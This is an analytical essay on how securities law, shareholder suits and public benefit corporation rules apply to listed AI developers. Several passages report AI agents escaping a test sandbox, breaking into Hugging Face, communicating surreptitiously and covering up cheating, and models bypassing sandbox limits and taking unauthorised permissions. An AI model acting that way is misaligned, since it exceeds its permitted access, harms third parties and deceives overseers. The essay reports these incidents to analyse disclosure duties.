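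Had they been listed, the answer would have turned on a definition. For Form 8-K, a cybersecurity incident is an unauthorised event "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information on them. OpenAI's agents launched their attack through OpenAI's systems, but the systems they put in jeopardy belonged to Hugging Face. Read literally, the rule puts the duty on the victim, if the victim is a listed company. (Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to withdraw the rule, so its current text needs checking.)

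On a stricter reading, agents that escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, arguably jeopardise the developer's own systems too, because they have defeated one of its security controls. OpenAI would then have had to judge, "without unreasonable delay", whether the incident was material. The form is due four business days after a company decides that an incident is material, not four business days after it discovers the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, it traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. If it had decided that day that the incident was material, the form would have been due on 24 July.

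OpenAI could have argued that the direct cost was trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The counterargument is that the break-in made something much worse look more likely, which counts toward materiality under Basic. Such incidents also bring investigations and worry customers. Anthropic warned its own investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry, as Ortutay reported.

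Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* doubts that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition. The disclosure rules do not depend on that question, because an investor loses the same amount whether a model's goals or a badly designed test caused the incident. The cause still matters when a company describes what happened. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed its incidents on misconfiguration, an explanation it later walked back. A listed company that misled investors in the same way could be sued.

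A listed developer would also have had to update its risk warnings in the next quarterly report if the incidents had materially changed them. It could not safely describe a break-in that had already happened as something that might happen. Anthropic's prospectus partly meets this standard. It acknowledges that models have bypassed network and sandbox limits and taken permissions that nobody had given them, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. However, CBS News lists access to third parties' systems among the things that Anthropic said its models *could* do, although they had already done it by October. If the filing does not disclose that access anywhere, investors got a weaker account than the public had received in July.

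California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, addresses incidents to protect the public rather than investors. It applies to large developers whether or not they are listed.

| | Form 8-K cybersecurity rule | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | A material incident that jeopardises its own systems or data | A "critical safety incident", such as a death or injury after loss of control of a model |
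| Deadline | Four business days after it decides the incident is material | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | Everyone | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

The July attack also fits California's law poorly. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage. The remaining category of reportable incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Breakthrough Journal article accepts that the agents communicated surreptitiously and covered up cheating. They were being tested at the time, but for hacking rather than deception, so OpenAI may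 well have had to report the incident. The report would have been due by 4 August and would not have been made public.

Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

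## Liability: who can sue a listed developer, and for what

If OpenAI had been listed in July and given a misleading account of the Hugging Face break-in, its shareholders could have sued it. Shareholders enforce much of disclosure law through private lawsuits, because the SEC can pursue only a small part of the possible cases. Three kinds of claim matter most for safety. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers false registration statements, Rule 10b-5 covers fraud at any time, and Delaware's *Caremark* cases cover directors who fail to supervise their company.

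| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 | *Caremark* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed | Someone made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with a purchase or sale of shares | Directors set up no system for monitoring a central risk, or ignored its warnings |
| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company itself | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Bad faith |
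| Reliance on the statement | Usually irrelevant | Necessary, but courts presume it for widely traded shares | Irrelevant |
| Loss | A fall below the offer price, or below the price paid if that was lower | A loss that the falsehood caused | Harm to the company |
| Who receives the money | Investors | Investors | The company |

### False statements in the registration statement

Investors have little to prove under Section 11. The company is liable even for an honest mistake in its registration statement, and investors need not have read it. Directors and underwriters are also liable unless they show that they investigated reasonably and believed what the statement said. Investors must sue within a year of discovering the error and within three years of the offering.

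Section 11 damages are limited because the law ignores anything a buyer paid above the offer price. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) gives a price of $127.44, $7.56 below the $135 offer price. Someone who bought at the June peak of $225.64 had lost $98.20 a share by then but could claim at most $7.56. The most that could be claimed on all the shares in the IPO, about 639 million with the overallotment, is $4.8 billion. SpaceX could reduce that amount by proving that part of the decline had another cause, such as a general fall in technology stocks. At Anthropic, a buyer who paid $111.50 at the opening would have no Section 11 damages until the price fell below the $83 offer price.

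### Proving which shares you bought

An investor suing under Section 11 must also show that they bought shares covered by the defective registration statement. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed this in Slack v. Pirani (2023). Slack went public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing holders sell straight to the market. On the first day, 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones were available for sale. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares over several months and sued when the price fell, but he could not show that any of his were registered.

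In an ordinary IPO, the lock-up temporarily prevents this problem by keeping insiders' unregistered shares off the market, so every share that trades comes from the offering. Once unregistered shares mix with registered ones, tracing becomes nearly impossible, because brokers hold their customers' shares in pooled accounts and the shares have no serial numbers. In Krim v. pcOrder.com (2005), the federal appeals court that covers Texas refused to accept statistical probability as proof, even though more than 99% of the shares on the market were registered when some of the investors bought.

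Anthropic may have weakened its buyers' claims if it let insiders sell shares on the market on the first day. The 23.6 million shares that existing holders sold as part of the IPO cause no difficulty, since the registration statement covered them. It would not cover any other shares that employees or early investors could sell that day. Even if Anthropic had registered employees' shares on Form S-8, the usual form for stock plans, they would fall under a separate registration statement. The prospectus's section on shares eligible for future sale should give the number of these other shares, which needs checking.

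If there were such shares, people who bought on the market could have lost their Section 11 claims from the first hour of trading, while people who received shares from the underwriters at $83 could still trace them. Either way, tracing will become harder as the lock-up ends in stages. If all 3.6 billion of the shares with early release dates reached the market, the 1.13 billion from the IPO would make up less than a quarter of the shares there. Someone who bought 100 shares would almost certainly own some registered ones but could not identify them.

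### Fraud, before and after a listing

Rule 10b-5 has no tracing requirement and covers everything a company tells investors, including interviews and posts by its chief executive. But it is much harder to use, because since 1995 investors have had to set out specific facts that strongly suggest intent or recklessness before they can demand the company's internal documents. Many cases fail at that point.

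The rule against lying to investors already applies to private companies. In 2018 the SEC accused Theranos, a private blood-testing company, of raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. In 2025 it brought a similar case against the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, alleging that people did work he had attributed to AI. The investors who put $122 billion into OpenAI in March therefore have the same protection against lies as Anthropic's shareholders.

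A listing makes it easier for investors to sue over false statements. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court let investors presume that a public share price reflects a company's public statements. A buyer who relied on the price has then relied indirectly on the false statement, so thousands of buyers can sue together as a class. OpenAI has no public share price, so each of its investors would have to show that a particular statement influenced them.

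Investors usually cannot sue a company for fraud just because it stayed silent. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage terminals for a heavy fuel oil whose market was about to shrink under new international limits on sulphur. An investor, Moab Partners, sued the company for not discussing the limits. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main false-statement clause of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the disclosure. They can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Section 11 is broader because it expressly covers required facts left out of a registration statement.

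If a listed developer discovers that a model has been hiding its objectives and says nothing, its shareholders probably have no claim under Rule 10b-5. They may well have a claim if the developer publishes a safety report that includes reassuring test results but omits that finding. This distinction makes sense for ordinary business news, but it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend publishing less about safety. Insiders who know about the finding still cannot legally trade on it if it is material.

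### Which safety promises a court would enforce

Courts dismiss claims over puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In Singh v. Cigna (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that an insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance were puffery. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously would almost certainly be puffery too.

Shareholders can more easily sue over statements that someone can check. After an explosion killed 29 people at one of Massey Energy's coal mines in 2010, a judge let shareholders sue partly because the company had published injury rates that it said were better than the industry's. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a statement that it had run a particular test before releasing a model, or that outsiders had examined the model.

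Investors can sometimes sue over a statement of opinion. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached it. Investors could therefore have a claim if a developer said "We believe this model is safe to release" without disclosing that it had skipped the relevant tests or that its own safety staff had objected.

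A promise is false only if the company did not intend to keep it at the time. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as committing the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside it, while treating any slowdown as a matter for the whole industry. Investors could easily check whether the evaluators arrived, but if Anthropic meant the promise in October and abandoned it a year later, they would have no claim over the original statement. They might have a claim if Anthropic kept saying it had evaluators after they had left.

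A warning can also mislead investors if it presents a problem the company already knows about as only a possibility. In 2021 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for allegedly doing this with a data security problem. Anthropic's warning about access to other organisations' systems is open to the same objection, though the company could answer that investors already knew about the breaches because it had announced them in July. It would be better placed to defend a claim about its governance, because it told investors that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*).

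Under a safe harbour that Congress created in 1995, investors generally can't sue a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings or the company did not know it was false. Congress excluded IPOs, in which buyers have no record of earlier public forecasts to judge by. If Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it expected its safety methods to keep pace with its models, it would have only a weaker, judge-made defence based on its warnings. The safe harbour would cover the same sentence in its first annual report.

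Rulings on companies' statements about AI have mostly followed these lines. In 2023 a judge in Ohio let shareholders of Upstart, an online lender, sue over statements that its AI model responded well to economic changes, but not over vaguer praise. In early 2025 a judge in New York let Section 11 claims proceed against GigaCloud, an online marketplace, for allegedly exaggerating its use of AI in its IPO documents, but dismissed the fraud claims for lack of evidence of intent. In 2024 a California judge dismissed a suit over Tesla's and Musk's statements about self-driving software, in part because many concerned future plans. None of these companies was a frontier developer, and no court has yet decided whether a statement about alignment is specific enough to be false.

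### Boards that ignore safety

The third kind of claim is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Before suing, the shareholder must usually ask the board to act or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Since *Caremark* in 1996, Delaware's courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's central risks, though incompetence alone does not make them liable.

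Boeing is the leading example of a shareholder suit over safety. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 a Delaware judge let a derivative suit proceed because shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly and did not require management to report on it. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle, and the company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Because the claim belonged to Boeing, the victims' families received none of the money.

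Because Anthropic has a safety and risk committee, shareholders would struggle to claim that its board had no oversight system. They would have to show that the committee was a sham, or that directors knew about something like the breaches of three organisations and deliberately did nothing. *Caremark* claims are also strongest when a company has broken the law, because courts are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks. Before California's frontier AI law, a developer could run dangerous tests without breaking any law written to address them. A board that ignored repeated violations of the new law would be easier to sue.

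SpaceX planned no safety committee at its IPO, which makes it look more like Boeing. But it is a Texas company, and according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Texas law presumes that its directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A board that never asked about safety might therefore avoid liability.

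### How SpaceX narrowed the right to sue

The SEC used to discourage companies from requiring shareholders to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It could do so because it controls when a registration statement takes effect. In 2012 Carlyle, an investment firm, dropped an arbitration clause from its IPO after the SEC's staff objected. On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that such clauses would no longer delay a listing. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026), the SEC reasoned that federal arbitration law generally requires courts to enforce these agreements and that its own job was to ensure disclosure. It took no position on whether any particular clause was valid.

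SpaceX used this freedom nine months later. Press accounts often say that its bylaws send shareholders to arbitration, but the procedure in SpaceX's filing is more complicated:

1. Nearly every shareholder dispute with the company, its directors, its underwriters or Musk must go to the Texas Business Court, a specialised state court.
2. If a court finally decides that the claim cannot go there, it goes to arbitration.
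3. If a court finally decides that arbitration is unavailable too, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston.
4. If that court lacks jurisdiction, it goes to the state courts of Harris County, which includes Houston.

Rule 10b-5 claims would end up in arbitration because only federal courts can hear them, so the Texas Business Court would have to turn them away. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that SpaceX's lawyers intended this, because the clause looks like an ordinary choice of court but in effect requires arbitration. State courts can hear Section 11 claims, so those would stay in the Business Court. A shareholder cannot start an arbitration until a judgment against using the Business Court can no longer be appealed, which could take years.

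The bylaws also ban class actions in all these venues and waive the right to a jury. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* points out that only SpaceX may combine separate claims. Deminor finances investors' lawsuits and so has a commercial interest in the issue, but its point about cost is sound. At the late November price, someone who bought 1,000 shares in the IPO had lost $7,560, while a serious securities case can cost millions. Even a pension fund with a million shares might hesitate to sue. SpaceX itself warned that the cost of a small claim could exceed the recovery.

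The 3% ownership threshold is another barrier to derivative suits, though shareholders can meet it as a group. National Law Review values a 3% stake at more than $53 billion at the offer price. That is nearly 400 million shares, or more than 60% of the number sold in the IPO. Musk and a few early investors could meet the threshold. The largest index fund managers might eventually meet it too, but fund managers rarely bring such suits. Texas law also lets SpaceX ask a court at the outset to declare that the directors reviewing a deal or a derivative claim are independent. Shareholders can reopen that question only with new facts.

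### Delaware and Anthropic

An Anthropic shareholder can bring a derivative suit with a single share if they owned it at the time of the wrong, although suits to enforce the company's public benefit purpose have a separate threshold. Delaware made derivative suits harder to prepare in 2025, when it restricted shareholders' inspection rights mostly to formal board documents. However, the lack of safety discussion in such documents was one of the things that helped shareholders in the Boeing case.

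Delaware also limits what a company can put in its charter or bylaws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX’s Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*, based on an interview with the law professor Mohsen Manesh, describes two statutes that stop companies from closing Delaware's courts to shareholders. One covers disputes under corporate law, and the other, passed in 2025, covers further claims, including those under federal securities law. So Anthropic could not simply copy SpaceX's bylaws. Delaware companies commonly require shareholders to bring internal disputes in the state's Court of Chancery and Section 11 claims in federal court, and both courts allow class actions. Whether Anthropic does the same has to be checked in the charter and bylaws filed with its registration statement.

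Delaware's courts are still hearing disputes over founder control. According to Legal 500, Cloudflare's founders are defending a suit there over their attempt to strengthen their control seven years after listing, and in late October a shareholder challenged Meta's plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. Anthropic's founders avoided that kind of suit by creating their Class F share before any public investors had bought shares.

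Federal arbitration law might override Delaware's statutes, though Manesh argues that it does not. In his view, a charter is a contract to which the state is a party, so if Delaware does not consent to arbitration, there is no agreement for federal law to enforce. The argument is novel, and no court has accepted it yet. If courts reject it, Delaware companies could try to adopt SpaceX's terms without moving to Texas.

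### Will SpaceX's terms survive in court?

SpaceX's position is strongest on the arbitration of fraud claims. The Supreme Court has allowed arbitration of securities claims since the 1980s, and in 2013 it enforced a class-action ban even though pursuing an individual claim would have cost more than the claimant could recover. Manesh thinks shareholders will have difficulty arguing that they never agreed to these terms, because corporate law generally treats buying shares as consent to the bylaws, whether or not the buyer has read them or bought in the IPO.

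The class-action ban is easier to challenge in the Texas Business Court, where federal arbitration law does not protect it. Shareholders could argue that the ban is unconscionable or contrary to public policy. They could also cite the provisions of the securities laws that void any agreement to waive compliance with them. SpaceX would probably reply that a class action is only a procedure, so banning it waives no right under those laws. There is little precedent either way. The ban is therefore weakest for Section 11 claims, which are also the easiest for investors to prove.

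SpaceX says a federal court has already upheld another Texas company's 3% threshold for derivative suits, but it acknowledges that courts might refuse to enforce its own arbitration clause or class-action ban. A judge who struck down one part would have to decide whether the rest was still enforceable.

Even if courts enforce its arbitration clause, SpaceX might face an impractical number of separate arbitrations, lawyers told Jarvis (2026) in *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Other companies seem to be waiting, as Manesh knew of only one other public company, Zion Oil & Gas, that had adopted a comparable clause since the SEC changed its policy.

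### Suits since the listings

As far as is publicly known, no shareholder had sued SpaceX or Anthropic over its registration statement by the end of November, although court dockets need checking. Manesh thought the fall in SpaceX's shares might prompt a Section 11 case, which would test the class-action ban directly.

SpaceX's bylaws bind shareholders but not the SEC, prosecutors or state governments. RTTNews' *Virginia And Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok AI Images* (23 November 2026) reported that the two states had sued the company over explicit deepfakes, including images of child sexual abuse, that users of Grok and the social network X had made and shared without the consent of the people depicted. The states say SpaceX lacked proper safeguards and overstated the safety of its AI products. SpaceX says it monitors accounts that try to create banned content and reports them to law enforcement.

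An investor could try to bring a securities claim on the same facts, but SpaceX appears to have warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" mode, which would help its defence. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they do not have to show that any shareholder lost money.

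## The public benefit purpose once shares trade

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware created in 2013 for businesses that pursue both profit and some wider good. Their charters state a public purpose, but PBC law does not let public officials enforce it. Consumer protection law, by contrast, lets a state act for its residents, which is why Virginia and Oregon could sue SpaceX over Grok. California's power over OpenAI comes from a separate agreement. Only shareholders can ask a court to enforce a PBC's duty to pursue both profit and its public purpose, and a listing lets far more of them do so.

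### What the law asks of directors

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of the state's general company law, requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders. The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter.

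Anthropic's public benefit purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". In 2021 it was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to charter documents quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. These purposes are so broad that either company's board could cite its own to justify releasing a powerful model, because it might speed up medical research, or withholding it, because it might be dangerous.

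The statute doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. Suppose a new model would earn $3 billion a quarter, but the safety staff want three more months to test it. One board waits and gives up the $3 billion. Another board, with the same test results, releases the model at once because it thinks the revenue and the model's usefulness outweigh the risk. Both boards have balanced the three interests, and the law protects both if their directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. The law therefore permits directors to sacrifice profit for the public but hardly ever obliges them to.

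Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware company may also help the public, but only as far as this serves the shareholders. In practice, this still gives them wide discretion. A conventional board could justify the same three months of testing by citing the company's reputation or the risk of lawsuits. PBC status matters most when directors cannot plausibly argue that a sacrifice will benefit shareholders later.

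Many American states allow but do not require directors of ordinary companies to consider employees, customers and communities when they sell the company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Bebchuk, Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, examined more than a hundred private equity buyouts under such laws. The directors had obtained gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very little for anyone else. PBC directors might do better because they have a duty to balance these interests. At Anthropic, a trust without a financial stake also elects most of the directors. But the study is a reason not to assume that directors will protect other groups just because the law allows it.

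### A report that the board writes about itself

At least once every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement about its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did.

So the board sets the standards for the company's public benefit and judges whether the company has met them. The law requires no independent audit, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). It also doesn't require the company to publish the statement, though a charter or bylaws can require publication, more frequent reports or an outside standard. Anthropic's charter and bylaws at listing need to be checked for such terms.

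Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that AI companies are good judges of whether their work benefits the public. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, she describes Silicon Valley as a bubble where people sincerely believe their work is good for humanity and may not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. A developer could report how many scientists use its models and how many tests it ran without saying whether the models had become more dangerous.

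A listing should make the statement more useful. A document sent to every shareholder of a widely held company will become public almost immediately, and a materially false figure in it could lead to a fraud suit. Publicity and the risk of a suit give the company a reason to be accurate, but also to choose modest objectives and vague standards.

### From $19 billion to $2 million

While Anthropic was private, shareholders needed 2% of its shares to sue over the balancing duty. Its last private funding round valued the company at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), so a 2% stake was worth about $19.3 billion. Only its largest investors, or a group of them, could have met that threshold, and most of them had little reason to sue Anthropic for focusing too much on profit.

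For a listed company, the threshold for bringing suit is 2% of the shares or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At the $83 offer price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, while 2% of the shares outstanding is 264 million. Without the dollar limit, the listing would have made suits even harder to bring. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the value of the outstanding shares at about $1.3 trillion after the first day, so 2% would be worth $26 billion.

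Shareholders can combine their holdings, so 400 people with $5,000 of stock each could sue together. A university endowment, a small fund, or many of Anthropic's own employees could also sue. The threshold depends on shares owned rather than voting power, so a business partner with non-voting Class N stock appears to qualify too. By contrast, SpaceX's 3% threshold for derivative suits amounts to tens of billions of dollars.

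As in other derivative suits, a campaigner who bought $2 million of stock today could challenge later decisions but not one made last month.

The lower threshold helps shareholders who want more profit as well as those who want to protect the mission. Shareholders' financial interests are also part of the balance, so a hedge fund that thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety can sue under the same section if it holds $2 million in stock. Hedge funds with that much stock are probably much easier to find than shareholders who want Anthropic to give up profit for its mission.

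### What could a suit win?

Delaware's courts had said almost nothing about PBC directors until 29 July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) call it the first ruling on those directors' fiduciary duties. They are lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, which reportedly advises Anthropic.

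The case concerned MPower Financing, a private PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025 it was about to breach a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered new money, on condition that they could convert about $109 million of MPower's debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to 85%.

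Holders of more than half the shares demanded a vote. MPower's chief executive and its lawyers also recommended one, but a committee of independent directors approved the deal without one. Shareholders with about 30% of the company sued the committee for breach of duty and the two funds for aiding the breach. Cook dismissed the whole case before trial.

He relied on a provision that deems PBC directors to have met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition rules out only waste, which Gibson Dunn describes as getting literally nothing for what the company gave up. MPower had received money it urgently needed, so the decision was not waste.

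Suppose Anthropic's board released a model despite serious warnings, and a shareholder sued for neglect of the public benefit. The release would bring in revenue, so it could hardly count as waste. Proving a conflict of interest would also be difficult because, under the statute, owning stock does not by itself create one when directors balance the three interests. Each co-founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who both sit on the board, could therefore count as disinterested when voting on a release that might add billions to their wealth.

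The shareholder's best argument would be that the directors were not informed, perhaps because nobody had shown them the test results. Even this might fail. Cook suggested that, under the stricter of two possible standards, the plaintiffs would have to allege that the directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests, and they had complained only about the search for better financing. If a later court read this literally, a shareholder with a safety complaint would also have to show that the board knew too little about profits. Another judge may well avoid such an odd result.

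A successful suit would probably not produce much money. Most companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages unless they acted in bad faith or disloyally. Under the PBC law, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when applying these charter terms, unless there was a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. A court might stop a transaction or make the board reconsider, but it would be much less likely to tell the board what to decide.

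Shareholders may have a more realistic chance of getting information. Cook noted twice that the plaintiffs could have asked to inspect MPower's records before they sued. An Anthropic shareholder who inspected the board's formal documents could learn whether the directors had discussed the public benefit at all. The prospect of such a request also gives directors a reason to keep proper records. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises many boards, reads the ruling as substantial protection but "not a free pass", and recommends keeping a clear record that directors considered the relevant interests. This advice could lead directors to consider those interests more carefully, or only to write better minutes.

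The ruling is weaker authority than it looks. The MPower plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and that they could not show gross negligence, and they raised too late their claim that no balancing had happened. A better-prepared shareholder might get further. Whether the ruling has been appealed still needs to be checked on the Delaware courts' docket. The plaintiffs also wanted more money for shareholders, and no court has yet decided a case in which shareholders accused a PBC of giving too little weight to its mission.

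### Selling the company

Cook's other holding is more useful to a board that takes its mission seriously. Under *Revlon*, a Delaware case from 1986, directors who sell control of a conventional company must try to get shareholders the best price. Cook held that PBC directors do not have this single goal, because the statute requires them to balance several interests. He left open whether courts should still scrutinize that balancing more closely than usual.

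Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter to show why this matters. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers had said the company was worth. Gadinis told the Associated Press that refusing would have violated the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to control a public forum. A PBC's directors could have taken that concern into account.

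For now, Anthropic hardly needs this protection because its founders can vote down an unwanted merger. It will matter after the founders' share expires, when a bidder could appeal directly to public shareholders and the board would need a lawful reason to refuse.

### The public benefit fund

Anthropic has also set aside at least 5% of its stock for a public benefit fund. The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, not far below the $81.3 billion the base offering raised. Amodei recently listed this contribution among Anthropic's costly choices in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces.

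The contribution reduced every other owner's percentage of the company, including the founders'. But it came before the IPO, so public investors knew about it when they bought, and it does not require Anthropic to give up anything later. The charter's purpose also concerns how Anthropic develops AI, and a large charitable gift does not make a model safer.

The fund could even create a mild incentive in the other direction, because it will have more to spend if Anthropic's shares rise. OpenAI's Foundation has the same problem but also appoints the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's fund has almost no votes. The fund's rules on who chooses the recipients and how quickly it may sell its shares need checking in the prospectus.

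### How a company stops being a PBC

Delaware used to make it hard for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required two-thirds of the voting stock to approve before a conventional company could become a PBC. Giving up PBC status also took a supermajority, until the state removed both requirements in 2020. Either change now needs only a board proposal and a majority of the outstanding votes, unless the company's charter requires more.

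At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share would provide the majority needed to drop PBC status if that counts as a general matter, but a board majority loyal to the trust could refuse to propose the change. The listing charter may also require a larger vote or the trust's consent, which needs checking. If it requires neither, the founders and directors could drop the status by agreeing to do so.

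xAI shows how quietly a private company can abandon the status. Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the form. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended the status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI in court of betraying its own mission. The exact date needs checking in Nevada's business records. A listed company would have had to put the change to its shareholders in a public document and report the amended charter within days. Everyone would have known, even if Musk had the votes to do it anyway.

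### Earlier listed companies with a mission

Only a few PBCs trade on an exchange, and Anthropic is far larger than any of the others. The insurer Lemonade listed as a PBC in 2020, with charitable giving as part of its product. The eyewear company Warby Parker and the online education company Coursera followed in 2021. Warby Parker's stated public benefit includes providing access to products and services that promote eye health.

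Veeva Systems, which makes software for the drug industry, listed as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, after Delaware had lowered the required vote. Its conversion shows that public shareholders will sometimes accept PBC status after they have invested. Readers would need to check the companies' proxy statements, the documents they send out before shareholder votes, to find out whether any listed PBC has since voted to give up the status.

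These companies are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure, because their missions fit their businesses. A reputation for generosity probably helps Lemonade sell insurance, and Warby Parker promotes eye health by selling glasses. None has a purpose that might require it to withhold its most profitable product.

Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade goods, is a more worrying precedent, though it was never a PBC. It listed in 2015 as a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. To keep the label, Etsy would have had to become a PBC. Before the deadline for converting, activist investors bought shares and demanded better results. The board replaced the chief executive in May 2017, and Etsy let its certification lapse later that year. According to CNA, Etsy cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not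 converting. That concern was fair in 2017, but investor pressure for higher profits also gave Etsy a reason not to convert.

Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School worries about the opposite failure, in which the people guarding a mission do too much. He co-wrote a paper, summarised in EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, on guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors of this kind, with power to protect the brand's social mission.

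In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's independent board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022, Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The paper counts the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 as a similar failure.

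The paper also attributes billions of dollars in lost market value at Unilever to the affair, but investors had other complaints at the time, including Unilever's bid for GSK's consumer business. The paper's warning about mission guardians is based on three companies, including Anthropic. Still, in two of them, people with formal power to put the mission first lost the one time they used it.

### Is the form good enough?

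In a 2023 post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who helped design Anthropic's structure argued that public benefit corporation law lets directors pursue the mission, and that the trust makes them more likely to want to. Without that legal freedom, they argued, trustees would struggle to find directors willing to risk lawsuits by giving up profit.

The prospectus strengthens this protection. Anthropic warned investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even at a cost to near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit, so a shareholder who complained about such a decision would find it hard to claim surprise. The company also told investors that it could not assure them of achieving its purpose, which would make it hard for shareholders who wanted more safety to claim that Anthropic had promised them a result.

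Gadinis thinks the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission, because it might not be able to remove a majority of the directors. Boston 25 News reports that the trust needs the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove its fourth director. Gadinis puts at least as much hope in public disclosure. He expects investors to ask a listed Anthropic many questions, and the company to answer more of them than the law requires to win their confidence.

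Tallarita's research gives him reason to doubt promises to look after people other than shareholders. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed him about what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita's buyout study suggests looking at who can appoint, pay and dismiss the directors before the purpose in the charter. Anthropic does better on that test than an ordinary PBC because public investors cannot replace its directors, although many of the people who run the company own a great deal of stock.

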